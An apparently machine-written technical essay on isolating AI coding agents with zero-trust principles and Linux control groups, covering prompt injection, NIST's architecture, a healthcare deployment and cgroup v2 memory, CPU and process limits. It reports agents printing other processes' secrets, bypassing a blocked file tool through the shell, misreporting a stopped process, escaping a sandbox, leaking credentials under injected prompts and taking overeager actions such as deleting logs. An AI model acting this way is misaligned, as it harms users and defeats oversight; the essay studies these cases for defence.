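# Zero-trust process isolation for AI agents in Linux control groups

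## AI agents as processes on a computer

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. The operating system treats each agent as a set of processes (running programs), which normally have all the permissions of the person who started them. Zero trust is a security approach that never grants access based on location or past approval. Applied to an agent, it replaces the inherited permissions with explicit rules that the agent cannot change. Linux can attach such rules to a control group (cgroup), a set of processes whose resource use the operating system counts and limits together.

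Many people run coding agents with no such boundary. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users and found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Another 35 had never used one. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and university forums. A third of the respondents work in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may well be lower.

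### From a request to a running command

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent on a Linux machine to fix a failing test. The developer's home folder holds a private SSH key, a file that proves the developer's identity to remote servers. A second agent is working on another project under the same account, and a database is running in the background.

The agent program first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on a remote server. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one action such as running a shell command. The agent program, not the model, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats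 until the model replies with an answer and no tool call. One request from the developer can lead to hundreds of calls. To fix failing tests, for example, an agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*).

Suppose the first call is `pytest`, a common test runner for Python. The agent program starts a new process, called its child, which runs a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts a child of its own to run pytest, and the tests may start further processes, for instance a small web server to test against. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, describe the same sequence for coding agents in general: the framework parses the model's request, starts a subprocess, collects the result and returns it to the model. On the developer's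 machine the family of processes looks like this:

```
agent program              user ID 1000
└── shell                  user ID 1000
    └── pytest             user ID 1000
        └── test server    user ID 1000
```

Each process has its own memory and its own list of open files. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that programs started by a single script cannot read each other's memory. To reach the disk or the network, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Opening a file, starting a child process and connecting to a server all require system calls. The kernel performs the operation or returns an error.

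The kernel decides what a process may do mostly by its user ID, a number that every process carries and that a child process inherits from its parent. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) write that conventional operating systems assume a user or service has a known identity with known privileges, and that the kernel allows or denies each system call accordingly.

### Why file permissions cannot tell the agent from its user

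On a well-kept machine, only the owner of the private key can read it. When a process tries to open the key, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the file owner's. This check blocks other accounts but not pytest, which runs under user ID 1000, the same as the developer's text editor. The kernel doesn't record whether a person or a language model's output led to the system call.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. Under all three, a process could also read the environment variables of another process of the same user. These are settings a program receives when it starts, and they often include API keys, which serve as passwords for online services. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code,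 but masked it every time under Gemini CLI. No mechanism in the agent programs explains the difference, so the masking is only the model's behaviour in that setting and can't be relied on. On the example machine, the agent that repairs the test could read the neighbouring agent's API key.

One remedy is to give the agent its own user ID, which NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends where possible. The kernel can then deny the agent access to the key. But someone has to decide which of the developer's files the new account may use, and two agents that share the account are again indistinguishable to the kernel.

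### Why checking the command is not enough

Agent programs have their own checks. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs shell commands. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Users can also approve trusted commands in advance, and Anthropic gives `npm test` as an example.

A reviewer who approves `npm test` approves whatever command the project's configuration file lists as its test, and the agent may be able to edit that file. Similarly, a reviewer who approves `pytest` sees one harmless word, but the process then executes all the test code in the project and the libraries it loads. According to NVIDIA, the agent program can inspect a tool call and its arguments only until control passes to the subprocess. After that, it can neither see nor control what the subprocess does, and attackers commonly exploit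 this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

An agent can bypass a tool's restrictions even when no attacker is involved. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in a mode that skips approval prompts. Li and colleagues gave a real model a task that involved such a write. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The check worked, but it applied only to the file tool. Codex CLI has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

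Human approval has a different weakness. NVIDIA warns that developers who must approve one action after another may stop reading them.

A kernel rule can cover all of an agent's processes, because even the test server three levels down needs a system call to open a file or a connection. But the system call shows only that a process is opening a file, not what the developer wanted. This is Sharma and Shah's main objection to treating an agent as a process, since a process has no place to record intent or delegated authority. Kernel rules therefore work best where the right decision does not depend on intent. For example, a test run should not open the SSH key for any reason.

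### Where the harm comes from

*Prompt injection* is text in a web page, file or tool result that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the loop puts everything into one prompt. A test's error output appears beside the developer's request, and the model can't reliably tell data from instructions. Pirch and colleagues found no attempt in the agents they studied to isolate one tool's data from another's within the model's context. NVIDIA considers injection the primary threat to coding agents and says the text can arrive through malicious repositories and pull requests, project history, instruction files that agents read at startup, and replies from tool servers. On the example machine, a library's error message might describe uploading the `.ssh` folder as a debugging step.

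A model can also do damage with no outsider involved. In an engineering post on screening tool calls, Anthropic lists four reasons for dangerous actions, including honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, it might use a credential it came across or delete something that seemed to be in the way. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving. Another example would be an agent that clears the developer's database to get a test to pass.

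*Runaway resource use* can occur without bad instructions or a bad decision. Zheng and colleagues recorded Claude Code on 144 software tasks, 33 with one model and 111 with another. In 28 of the 33 tasks and 108 of the 111, the agent ran the same test in three or more consecutive commands. The longest stretch had 56 repetitions. Rerunning tests is a normal part of software work, so these counts do not measure failure. However, memory accumulated over the retries, by up to 502 MB, which leaves less for other programs on a shared machine.

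Prasakis argues that the cause of an agent's hostile behavior does not matter to someone building a boundary, and treats the agent as a fully privileged adversary inside the sandbox whether injection or the model's own error turned it hostile. This is the safer assumption for the boundary itself, because a boundary that stops a determined attacker will generally stop a mistake as well. The cause does matter when choosing the measures around the boundary. Filtering web pages for hidden instructions may reduce injection but will not help with a test suite that leaks memory, and a memory limit will not prevent a theft that needs only a few kilobytes.

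### Five test situations

The following five situations on the developer's machine serve as tests for the isolation mechanisms. Each mechanism is relevant to only some of them.

The *memory spike* is a test suite that suddenly needs 4 GB. The figure comes from the most extreme task Zheng and colleagues measured, on a medical imaging library, where memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds. The least demanding task peaked at 197 MB. If the machine runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, and it may kill the database or the other agent instead of the test suite.

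The *surviving background process* is the test server that is still running after the developer has closed the session. When a parent process exits, its children keep running, and the kernel assigns them a new parent, usually process number 1. Li and colleagues saw this in Claude Code. In all five runs, its stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly. A leftover test server is mostly a nuisance, but hostile code can survive in the same way. *OS isolation*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, describes a student's submission that starts a background program to keep running after the submission has been graded.

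In the *copied key* situation, a process reads the private SSH key and sends it to an outside server. The file read and the network connection must both be permitted, so blocking either one prevents the leak. Little can be undone afterward. Claude Code can restore files it edited, but Anthropic notes that it cannot undo actions on remote systems, and the developer would have to replace the key everywhere it grants access.

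In a *request to a helper service*, the agent's own processes do almost nothing. Many machines run Docker, a program for starting containers, which are packaged sets of processes with their own view of the system. Docker's background service normally has administrator rights and takes requests through a file called a socket. A process that can write to the socket can have the service start a new container with access to the machine's entire disk. The UT Austin slides include a launch command that gives a container both the disk and the socket, as an example of a container that protects nothing. Processes in a container started this way descend from the service, not the agent, so a limit on the agent's family of processes does not apply to them. The database raises a milder form of the same problem because a heavy query from the agent uses the database's memory, not the agent's.

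A process that exploits a *kernel flaw* may be able to switch off every rule on file access, memory or process membership, because the kernel enforces them all. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for the agent for this reason, though it does not count that among its mandatory controls. Agents can find flaws without a human attacker's help. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by discovering and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities. Prasakis describes that chain as a way past network controls and does not attribute it to the kernel, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often kernels fail.

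## What zero trust means for an agent's process

A process that runs under the developer's user ID can open the developer's files because the developer logged in earlier. Company networks long worked similarly. A computer behind the firewall could reach most of the company's servers, and so could an attacker who took it over. Zero trust is a response to this weakness. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the definition that governments and AI companies now cite in their guidance on agents.

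### NIST's definition

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate access decisions for each request on "a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should grant only the permissions that the job requires, a principle called least privilege. A *zero trust architecture* is an organisation's plan for applying these concepts. No single product provides one, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to use both zero trust and older perimeter defences.

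A *subject* is a person, an application or another non-human entity that requests access to a *resource*, such as data, a service, a printer or computing capacity. An agent's process therefore counts as a subject, although the document predates coding agents and deals mostly with networks.

Two components control a subject's access to a resource. The *policy decision point* decides whether to grant access, and the *policy enforcement point* opens, monitors and closes the connection. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which passes it to the enforcement point. These components communicate over a channel separate from the one that carries application data.

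On the developer's machine, a supervisor could set the policy. This trusted program runs outside the agent, creates the control group, sets its rules, starts the agent and cleans up afterward. It might let the agent read and write one project folder but open nothing in `.ssh`. Whenever a process in the group makes a system call, the kernel would check the request against the rules the supervisor has already set, decide whether to allow it and enforce that decision. A supervisor that decides on unfamiliar requests as they arrive comes closer to NIST's model, but the process has to wait for each answer.

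NIST uses an airport to explain why the position of the enforcement point matters. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area, where the checkpoint can no longer apply rules to them. The boarding area is an *implicit trust zone*. The goal of zero trust is to make such zones as small as possible by moving enforcement closer to the resource. On an ordinary Linux machine, the login screen is the checkpoint and everything the user owns is the boarding area. A rule that the kernel applies when a process opens a particular file makes that zone much smaller.

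### The tenets applied to a process

The document sets out seven tenets and describes them as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. In short form:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access and takes the current state of the subject and its device into account.
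5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access and continue during it.
7. The organisation collects information on its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve security.

Some of this concerns company networks only, such as encrypting traffic between offices. Five principles carry over to a process on a single machine.

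| Principle | Rule for a process | On the example machine |
|---|---|---|
| No trust from account or location | Running as a known user or on a company computer grants nothing by itself | pytest cannot open the SSH key, although it runs as the key's owner |
| Least privilege for each task | Permissions fit the current task and end with it | The agent can write to its own project but not to the other agent's |
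| A decision at each access | Permission for one resource does not extend to another | A connection to a package server gives no access to the database |
| Assumed compromise | The rules hold even if the agent already follows an attacker's instructions | The test server cannot remove a restriction that applies to the agent |
| Records of every decision | A log outside the agent's reach shows grants and refusals | The developer can see that pytest tried to open the key |

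"A decision at each access" can overstate how often checks happen. NIST grants access per session and accepts that the check may have happened "sometime recently". Linux similarly checks file permissions only when a process opens a file, so a process that already has the file open keeps its access even if the developer withdraws permission halfway through a task.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn about old approvals of this kind in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one hypothetical case, a company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent and checks permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over the component and uses the cached approval to call account-management functions. Because the company has barely separated its agents, the attacker then moves to those that handle billing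 and refunds.

The agencies tell organisations to align their controls with NIST's architecture and to use a central decision point for each action. They also want each agent to have its own identity, and they would forbid agents to change their own privileges or write to their logs. On Linux, an agent that can edit the supervisor's policy file can grant itself access, and if it can also edit the log, it can hide that it did so. Even with such controls, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out giving an agent access to a developer's SSH key.

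AI companies have adapted the same ideas. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide that advises organisations deploying agents to assume that a breach has already happened. Its additions to the general principles include permissions for each task and protection against poisoned memory, meaning harmful instructions that an agent stores and later rereads. The guide has three tiers of controls for organisations of differing maturity and risk tolerance, and its eight-phase implementation plan includes sandboxing.

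### Zero trust and isolation

Zero trust governs how a subject obtains access, while isolation limits which programs and resources can interact at all. Many products combine the two, but each can exist alone.

Suppose a company database checks a short-lived credential and a policy on every query, while the agent that sends the queries runs without restrictions on a developer's laptop. The database applies zero trust, but nothing isolates the agent, which can read a neighbouring agent's API key or use up the laptop's memory. Now suppose the agent runs in a virtual machine that contains only the project folder and a permanent password for the database. The agent is well isolated from the laptop, but the database accepts any request that includes the password.

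An attack on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, shows that an access rule can fail even when isolation works. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user selects, and a network filter allows connections only to approved destinations. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, outside researchers placed a file in that folder with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. Nothing escaped the virtual machine, but the filter allowed the upload because Cowork must connect to Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, which now passes only requests that carry the session's own credential. This applies zero trust because the proxy checks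 each request instead of approving everything sent to a known address.

Isolation can also make it harder to keep records. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that these logs do not replace live monitoring.

To stop an agent, responders need to both kill its process and revoke its credentials. Killing the process ends the agent's activity on the machine, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that another service may still accept a credential the agent obtained earlier. Revoking the credential alone does not stop work already under way.

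Of the five test situations, the memory spike calls for isolation alone. The test suite needs some memory, so the useful limit is on how much it can take from other programs. Either approach can prevent the copied key. The developer can keep the key out of the agent's environment, or the kernel can refuse to open it. Anthropic's guide appears to favour the first remedy. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of unofficial notes on the guide, reports that the guide's test for a control is whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Extra steps and rate limits lose much of their value against a program that can retry with almost no effort, so the guide favours controls that remove a capability.

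### Why enforcement belongs outside the agent

The case for placing enforcement outside the agent program rests on three premises:

1. Untrusted text can steer the model.
2. The agent holds its user's permissions.
3. Checks inside the agent's own program are within the agent's reach.

If all three are true, a limit that must hold when the model goes wrong needs something outside the agent to enforce it.

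The argument holds even if untrusted text rarely steers the model, because a key needs to leak only once. On a prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had submitted the prompt, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

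Giving the agent its own account weakens the second premise but not the conclusion, because the kernel enforces the account's limits from outside the agent. Broad permissions are dangerous even when the agent has no flaw. The six agencies describe a purchasing agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them.

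The third premise is the most open to dispute, since an agent program can contain careful checks. Earlier experiments on Gemini CLI and Codex CLI showed that shell commands and outside tools can bypass such checks. An attacker can also tamper with the files a check reads. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user agrees.

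The component that enforces isolation must be outside the agent, and it must not grant exceptions just because the agent asks for them. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, but Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can still get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

Kernel controls suit files and local processes, but when an agent sends a request to Docker or a database, only the connection is visible to the kernel, not what the service then does. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as enforcing a spending limit in the payment system.

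The agent's own checks are still useful. Anthropic's automatic reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Many of those actions would use permissions the agent legitimately has, so a kernel rule would let them through. An outer limit is also needed because the reviewer misses the other 17% or so.

### What still has to be trusted

Enforcing rules outside the agent shifts trust to other components. The *trusted base* of a guarantee is the set of components that must work correctly for it to hold. In a *governed cgroup*, the supervisor sets the control group's membership, limits and attached rules, and the agent inside cannot change them. If a rule on this group protects the SSH key, the trusted base for that protection includes the kernel, any code an administrator has loaded into it, the supervisor, the policy file and anyone with administrator rights on the machine.

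NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" also depends on components that must be trusted, and it lists subversion of the decision process among the threats. A design cannot assume that every component is breached at once. An attacker who has taken over the kernel can switch off the rules and falsify the local log. Sending log entries to another machine as they are written at least preserves the record of what happened before the takeover.

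Zero trust still requires trusting the kernel, but that is easier to justify than trusting the model. The kernel compares a request with a fixed rule and does not interpret prose, so an attacker cannot persuade it and needs a software flaw or a configuration mistake. However, the Linux kernel is very large, and researchers regularly find flaws in it.

Anthropic's experience with its products suggests that newly written components deserve more suspicion than established ones. The company reports that its virtual machines, system-call filters and gVisor (a sandbox that handles a container's system calls outside the main kernel) have been dependable. Its own network proxy was the part that failed in the Cowork attack. This evidence covers one company over about two years, and it doesn't show that established tools are safe against an attacker who has an unknown kernel flaw. Still, it suggests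 keeping the supervisor small, because the supervisor is usually custom code with a great deal of authority.

### When a permitted action is unwanted

A second objection is that verifying an agent's identity does not establish whether an action is what the user wanted. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. Every check passes because the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

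The agencies describe a cruder case, in which an agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on company devices. Someone asks it to apply a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it installs the update and deletes the logs. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, because installing updates does not require access to the logs.

Narrowing an agent's permissions does not always help. The agent on the developer's machine needs write access to the project folder to fix the failing test, but it could also use that access to delete the test. The kernel would allow the deletion because the request is valid, comes from the right agent and applies to an allowed folder. A supervisor could make the test files read-only, but then the agent could not fix an incorrect test.

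OpenAI suggests measuring the most serious outcome an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the agent can propose a change but cannot merge it into the shared code, the deleted test is a bad proposal that a colleague may reject. If the agent can publish the software directly, the change may reach customers. The agent has the same permission to edit files in both cases, and what the developer wanted is equally uncertain. The objection therefore still applies to any claim that zero trust makes an agent's actions correct. Zero trust can limit the effects of a wrong action, but only if someone has chosen sensible boundaries for the task.

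### A zero-trust design for agents in healthcare

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies these ideas to nine agents at a healthcare technology company that handles patient data. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and run Claude on cloud servers. OpenClaw lets agents run shell commands and rewrite their own instruction files. Maiti uses a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues as a catalogue of attacks. In that study, one OpenClaw agent disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to see them.

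The design has four layers and runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines.

| Layer | Threat | What enforces it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor sandbox | Harmful commands that could reach the host or other containers | gVisor, between the container and the host's kernel | 2–5 ms for each new connection; sequential file reads 20–40% slower |
| Credential proxy | Theft of API keys | A second container that holds the keys and adds them to requests | No figure |
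| Network allowlist | Sending patient data to an unapproved destination | Kubernetes network rules | No figure, but the list needs updating when addresses change |
| Prompt labels and rules | Prompt injection and false identities | The model, which has instructions to distrust labelled text | No figure |

Maiti calls the prompt layer the most brittle of the four because it works inside the model, while the sandbox, the proxy and the allowlist work outside it. The design is less purely zero trust than its subtitle suggests. The gVisor layer provides isolation, while the credential proxy comes closest to NIST's model because it applies limits to individual requests.

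Maiti considers the overhead acceptable because a reply from the model takes 500–3,000 ms, much longer than the connection delay, and because the model does not wait for file reads. That reasoning may not hold for coding agents, whose test suites can read thousands of files. The paper does not explain how Maiti measured the overhead.

There is little evidence that the design works. On 11 March 2026, an automated audit of the nine servers found four serious problems, including twelve API keys in one agent's shell startup file and two credential files that every account on the machine could read. The company fixed all four that day, and six of the nine servers had nothing worse than low-severity findings. The results show that the audit can find misplaced keys, but they don't test the four layers, which were still a migration target when Maiti wrote. The latest server version had a firewall,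 logging of outgoing connections and the prompt rules, but lacked gVisor, the credential proxy and the allowlist for each agent. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

Maiti assesses the design against attacks by matching each of Shapira and colleagues' eleven cases to a layer that should address it. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and direct protection against nine in the discussion, but the list supports eight. Of the other three, one is only partly addressed, one concerns the model provider and one describes helpful behaviour that needs no defence. Maiti does not report testing the finished design against the attacks, so protection in the eight supported cases is still a prediction.

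The Cowork attack gives a reason to doubt that the paper's allowlists would stop an agent from leaking files. Every one of them includes Anthropic's servers, through which Cowork leaked files. The credential proxy would keep the company's own keys from the agent, but an attacker can supply a different key, as happened with Cowork. Maiti describes no rule requiring all traffic to approved destinations to go through the proxy.

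The auditor is also a weak point in the trusted base, because it is an AI agent with remote access to all nine servers. Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company records the auditor's actions in logs that the auditor cannot alter, which helps an investigator afterward but does not prevent a manipulated auditor from changing a server. As one option for future work, Maiti suggests using a conventional scanning program instead, which would avoid the risk of prompt injection.

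The design relies on the containers' resource limits to handle endless loops and exhausted memory. On Linux, Kubernetes sets those limits through control groups.

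## What a control group limits and what it leaves open

A supervisor can also use control groups directly on a developer's machine, without a container system such as Kubernetes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official reference, describes a core that records which process belongs to which group and a separate controller for each type of resource that counts and limits its use.

Google engineers began work on control groups in 2006 because Linux had many controls for single processes but few for groups of related ones (Menage, *Adding Generic Process Containers to the Linux Kernel*). Control groups entered mainline Linux in January 2008. Kerrisk (2023), in *Control Groups (cgroups)*, says years of uncoordinated additions made a redesign necessary. The new version, cgroup v2, became official in March 2016.

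### The tree of groups

The groups form a tree, which Linux presents as folders under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Creating a folder creates a group, and the kernel fills the folder with files for settings and statistics. To set a limit, a supervisor writes a value to one of these files. The developer's machine could have this tree:

```
/sys/fs/cgroup
├── database         the database
└── agents           no processes of its own; limit of 6 GB
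    ├── agent-1      agent program, shell, pytest, test server
    └── agent-2      the second agent
```

Every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the group of the process that created it, so the shell, pytest and the test server all start in `agent-1` without the supervisor having to find them. Moving a process to another group does not move the children it already has. A supervisor should therefore put the agent program in its group before the program starts anything else.

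A limit covers a group and everything below it. If `agent-1` and `agent-2` may each use 4 GB of memory and their parent group, `agents`, may use 6 GB, the two agents together cannot use more than 6 GB. According to Linux man-pages' *cgroups* (2026), groups lower in the tree cannot exceed a limit set higher up. If `agent-1` created a subgroup with a 100 GB limit, the 4 GB limit above it would still apply.

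A new group restricts nothing at first. Its limits on memory, processor time and other resources start at `max`, which means no limit. The files for setting these limits appear only after the parent group enables the relevant controller.

### What the kernel does at each limit

The main memory limit is `memory.max`. When a group reaches it, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory from the group by dropping cached copies of files, which it can read again later, or by moving other data to swap, an area on disk that supplements memory. If that does not free enough, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process in the group, but nothing outside it. Some requests for memory instead fail with an error, which the program has to handle.

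By default, the kernel's out-of-memory killer may end only some of a group's processes. For example, it might kill pytest and leave the test server running. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill all the group's processes together, except any that an administrator has exempted. This avoids leaving jobs partly running, but if the agent program shares a group with its tests, one test that uses too much memory ends the whole session. Putting the tests in a child group with its own memory limit would keep the agent program running.

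When a group's memory use exceeds a second setting, `memory.high`, the kernel throttles the group's processes and reclaims their memory aggressively instead of killing any of them. In extreme conditions, this may not keep the group below the threshold. Heo recommends `memory.high` where a program outside the group monitors the group and can grant more memory or end the job. Without such a program, a test suite that needs more memory may run slowly for a long time.

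Neither setting limits swap, which has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`. If a supervisor sets only `memory.max`, a test that leaks memory can fill the machine's swap.

`cpu.max` contains two numbers, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. Once the group's threads (the separately scheduled strands of work within a process) have used the quota, they must wait for the next period, but they are not killed. Kerrisk demonstrates this with a program that only uses up processor time. It ran at 99.86% of one processor until he moved it to a group with a quota of 50,000 in every 100,000 microseconds, and within a few seconds it fell to exactly 50%.

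The kernel gives each processor its share of the quota in slices, which are 5 milliseconds long by default, according to *CFS Bandwidth Control* in the Linux kernel documentation. Because a processor can carry a little unused time forward, a group may exceed its quota by up to 1 millisecond per processor in some periods. A group also has to wait when its parent's quota runs out, even if the group has time left.

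`cpu.max` does not cover real-time processes, which run under a different scheduling policy that Linux normally reserves for privileged users. It also limits only the rate of use, so an agent can use two processors' worth of time for a week without exceeding the limit. A limit on processor time does not work as a deadline either, because the kernel doesn't count the time a process spends waiting. UT Austin's *Sandbox mechanics*, another set of course slides, gives the example of a job that runs for 10 seconds on the clock but uses only 5 seconds of processor time. A supervisor that must stop an agent after an hour needs its own timer.

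`pids.max` limits the number of processes in a group, counting each thread separately, so a single program with 40 threads takes up 40 places. At the limit, the system call that creates a process returns an error, and existing processes keep running. In Kerrisk's example, a shell in a group with a limit of five tries to start five background programs. The shell itself takes up one place, so four programs start and the fifth fails after several retries.

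`io.max` sets separate limits on reads and writes for each device, in bytes or operations per second. The kernel delays requests above the limit, although it allows short bursts. No controller limits how much disk space a group's files take up. An agent that writes slowly can still fill the disk and stop the database from working, so preventing this requires a separate storage quota.

Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` stops every process in the group and in the groups below it until someone writes 0. Freezing can take a moment, and the kernel reports when it is complete. Frozen processes keep their memory, so a responder can examine a suspicious agent without losing its state.

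Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill`, available since Linux 5.14 in 2021, kills every process in a control group and its descendant groups. Before that, a supervisor had to read the list of processes and kill them one at a time, while the remaining ones could start new processes. Freezing the group first prevented this but delayed the cleanup. Lennart, a developer of systemd (the program that manages services on most Linux systems), welcomed the file because it removed this race and was always quick.

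Brauner (2021), who wrote the change, points out that `cgroup.kill` also kills processes with private process numbers, such as those in containers. If the program that writes to the file is in the group, it is killed too, which is one reason to keep the supervisor outside.

### A worked example

Suppose the supervisor gives `agent-1` a limit of 4 GB of memory, two processors' worth of time and 512 processes:

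```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/agents/agent-1
echo 4294967296      > memory.max
echo "200000 100000" > cpu.max
echo 512             > pids.max
```

The second setting allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of elapsed time, so two busy threads can run continuously. On a machine with eight processors, eight busy threads use up the quota in 25 milliseconds and then wait for the remaining 75. A test suite that needs 60 seconds of processor time takes at least 30 seconds, apart from small overruns of the quota, however many processors the machine has.

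Now suppose a faulty test script starts a copy of itself, and every copy does the same in each round. If the group contains only that one single-threaded process at the start, the count after *n* rounds is 2ⁿ:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... | 256 | 512 | still 512 |

If the group contained only the script's processes, the ninth doubling would reach the limit exactly, and every attempt to create a process in the tenth round would fail. In practice, the script would hit the limit during the ninth round, because the agent program, the shell and their threads already count toward it.

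The processor and memory limits still apply to the 512 processes. If all of the processes are busy, each gets an average of about 0.4 milliseconds of processor time per period. The memory limit leaves an average of 8 MB for each process, so if they need more than that, the group runs out of memory before it reaches the process limit.

Once the group reaches its process limit, the agent cannot run even a simple command. Kerrisk had to open a second shell outside his test group to read the process count, because the shell inside the group could no longer start a program. A supervisor inside the group would have the same difficulty just when it needed to intervene.

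The kernel keeps counters that show whether a control group hit its limits. `pids.events` counts refused processes, `memory.events` counts out-of-memory kills, and `cpu.stat` shows how long the group had to wait for CPU time. UT Austin advises reading them after every job instead of guessing from missing output. Otherwise, an agent may mistake a killed test for a failing one and try to fix code that works.

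### The memory spike and the surviving process

The memory spike's 4,060 MB peak would barely fit within the 4 GB limit, and everything else in `agent-1` counts toward the same total. If the group reaches the limit and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, the out-of-memory killer ends a process in `agent-1`, not the database or the second agent.

Other processes may still be at risk if the machine runs short of memory, because `memory.max` sets a ceiling but reserves nothing. Suppose a machine has 8 GB of memory, a database uses 3 GB, and two agents have limits of 4 GB each but no shared limit. If both agents grow to 3 GB, the total is 9 GB, although neither agent has exceeded its limit. The kernel may then have to kill a process, and it may choose the database.

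A shared limit of 4 GB on `agents` would leave 4 GB for everything else. Setting `memory.min` on the database's group stops the kernel from reclaiming the database's memory up to a chosen amount. It does not by itself exempt the database from the out-of-memory killer, so a limit on the agents is still necessary.

The surviving background process is easier to handle. The test server gets a new parent but stays in `agent-1`. A supervisor that follows parent-child links would lose track of it, but writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group, whether or not the supervisor has tracked it. This would have stopped the process that Claude Code's own stop command left running, if that process was still in the group.

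After killing the processes in `agent-1`, the supervisor should check `cgroup.events`, where the value `populated` changes to 0 once no live process remains in the group or its descendants. Killing the processes does not remove the files they wrote. If hostile code has set up a program to run later through a scheduling service, that program will start in a group set by the service, and `cgroup.kill` on `agent-1` will not kill it.

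### The exact guarantee

With the example settings, the processes in `agent-1` and any groups below it can together:

- hold no more than 4 GB of the memory that the kernel charges to them, although the total may go over temporarily
- receive no more than 200 milliseconds of processor time in each 100-millisecond period, plus up to 1 millisecond per processor in some periods
- create no process or thread that would take the total above 512.

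If the group reaches its memory limit, the kernel kills processes only inside that group. If the supervisor uses `cgroup.kill`, the kernel kills every process in the group and its subgroups, including any that start during the operation.

This guarantee depends on several conditions:

1. The supervisor has switched on the controllers and set the limits.
2. The agent's processes started in the group. If one moves in later, the memory it already uses stays charged to its old group.
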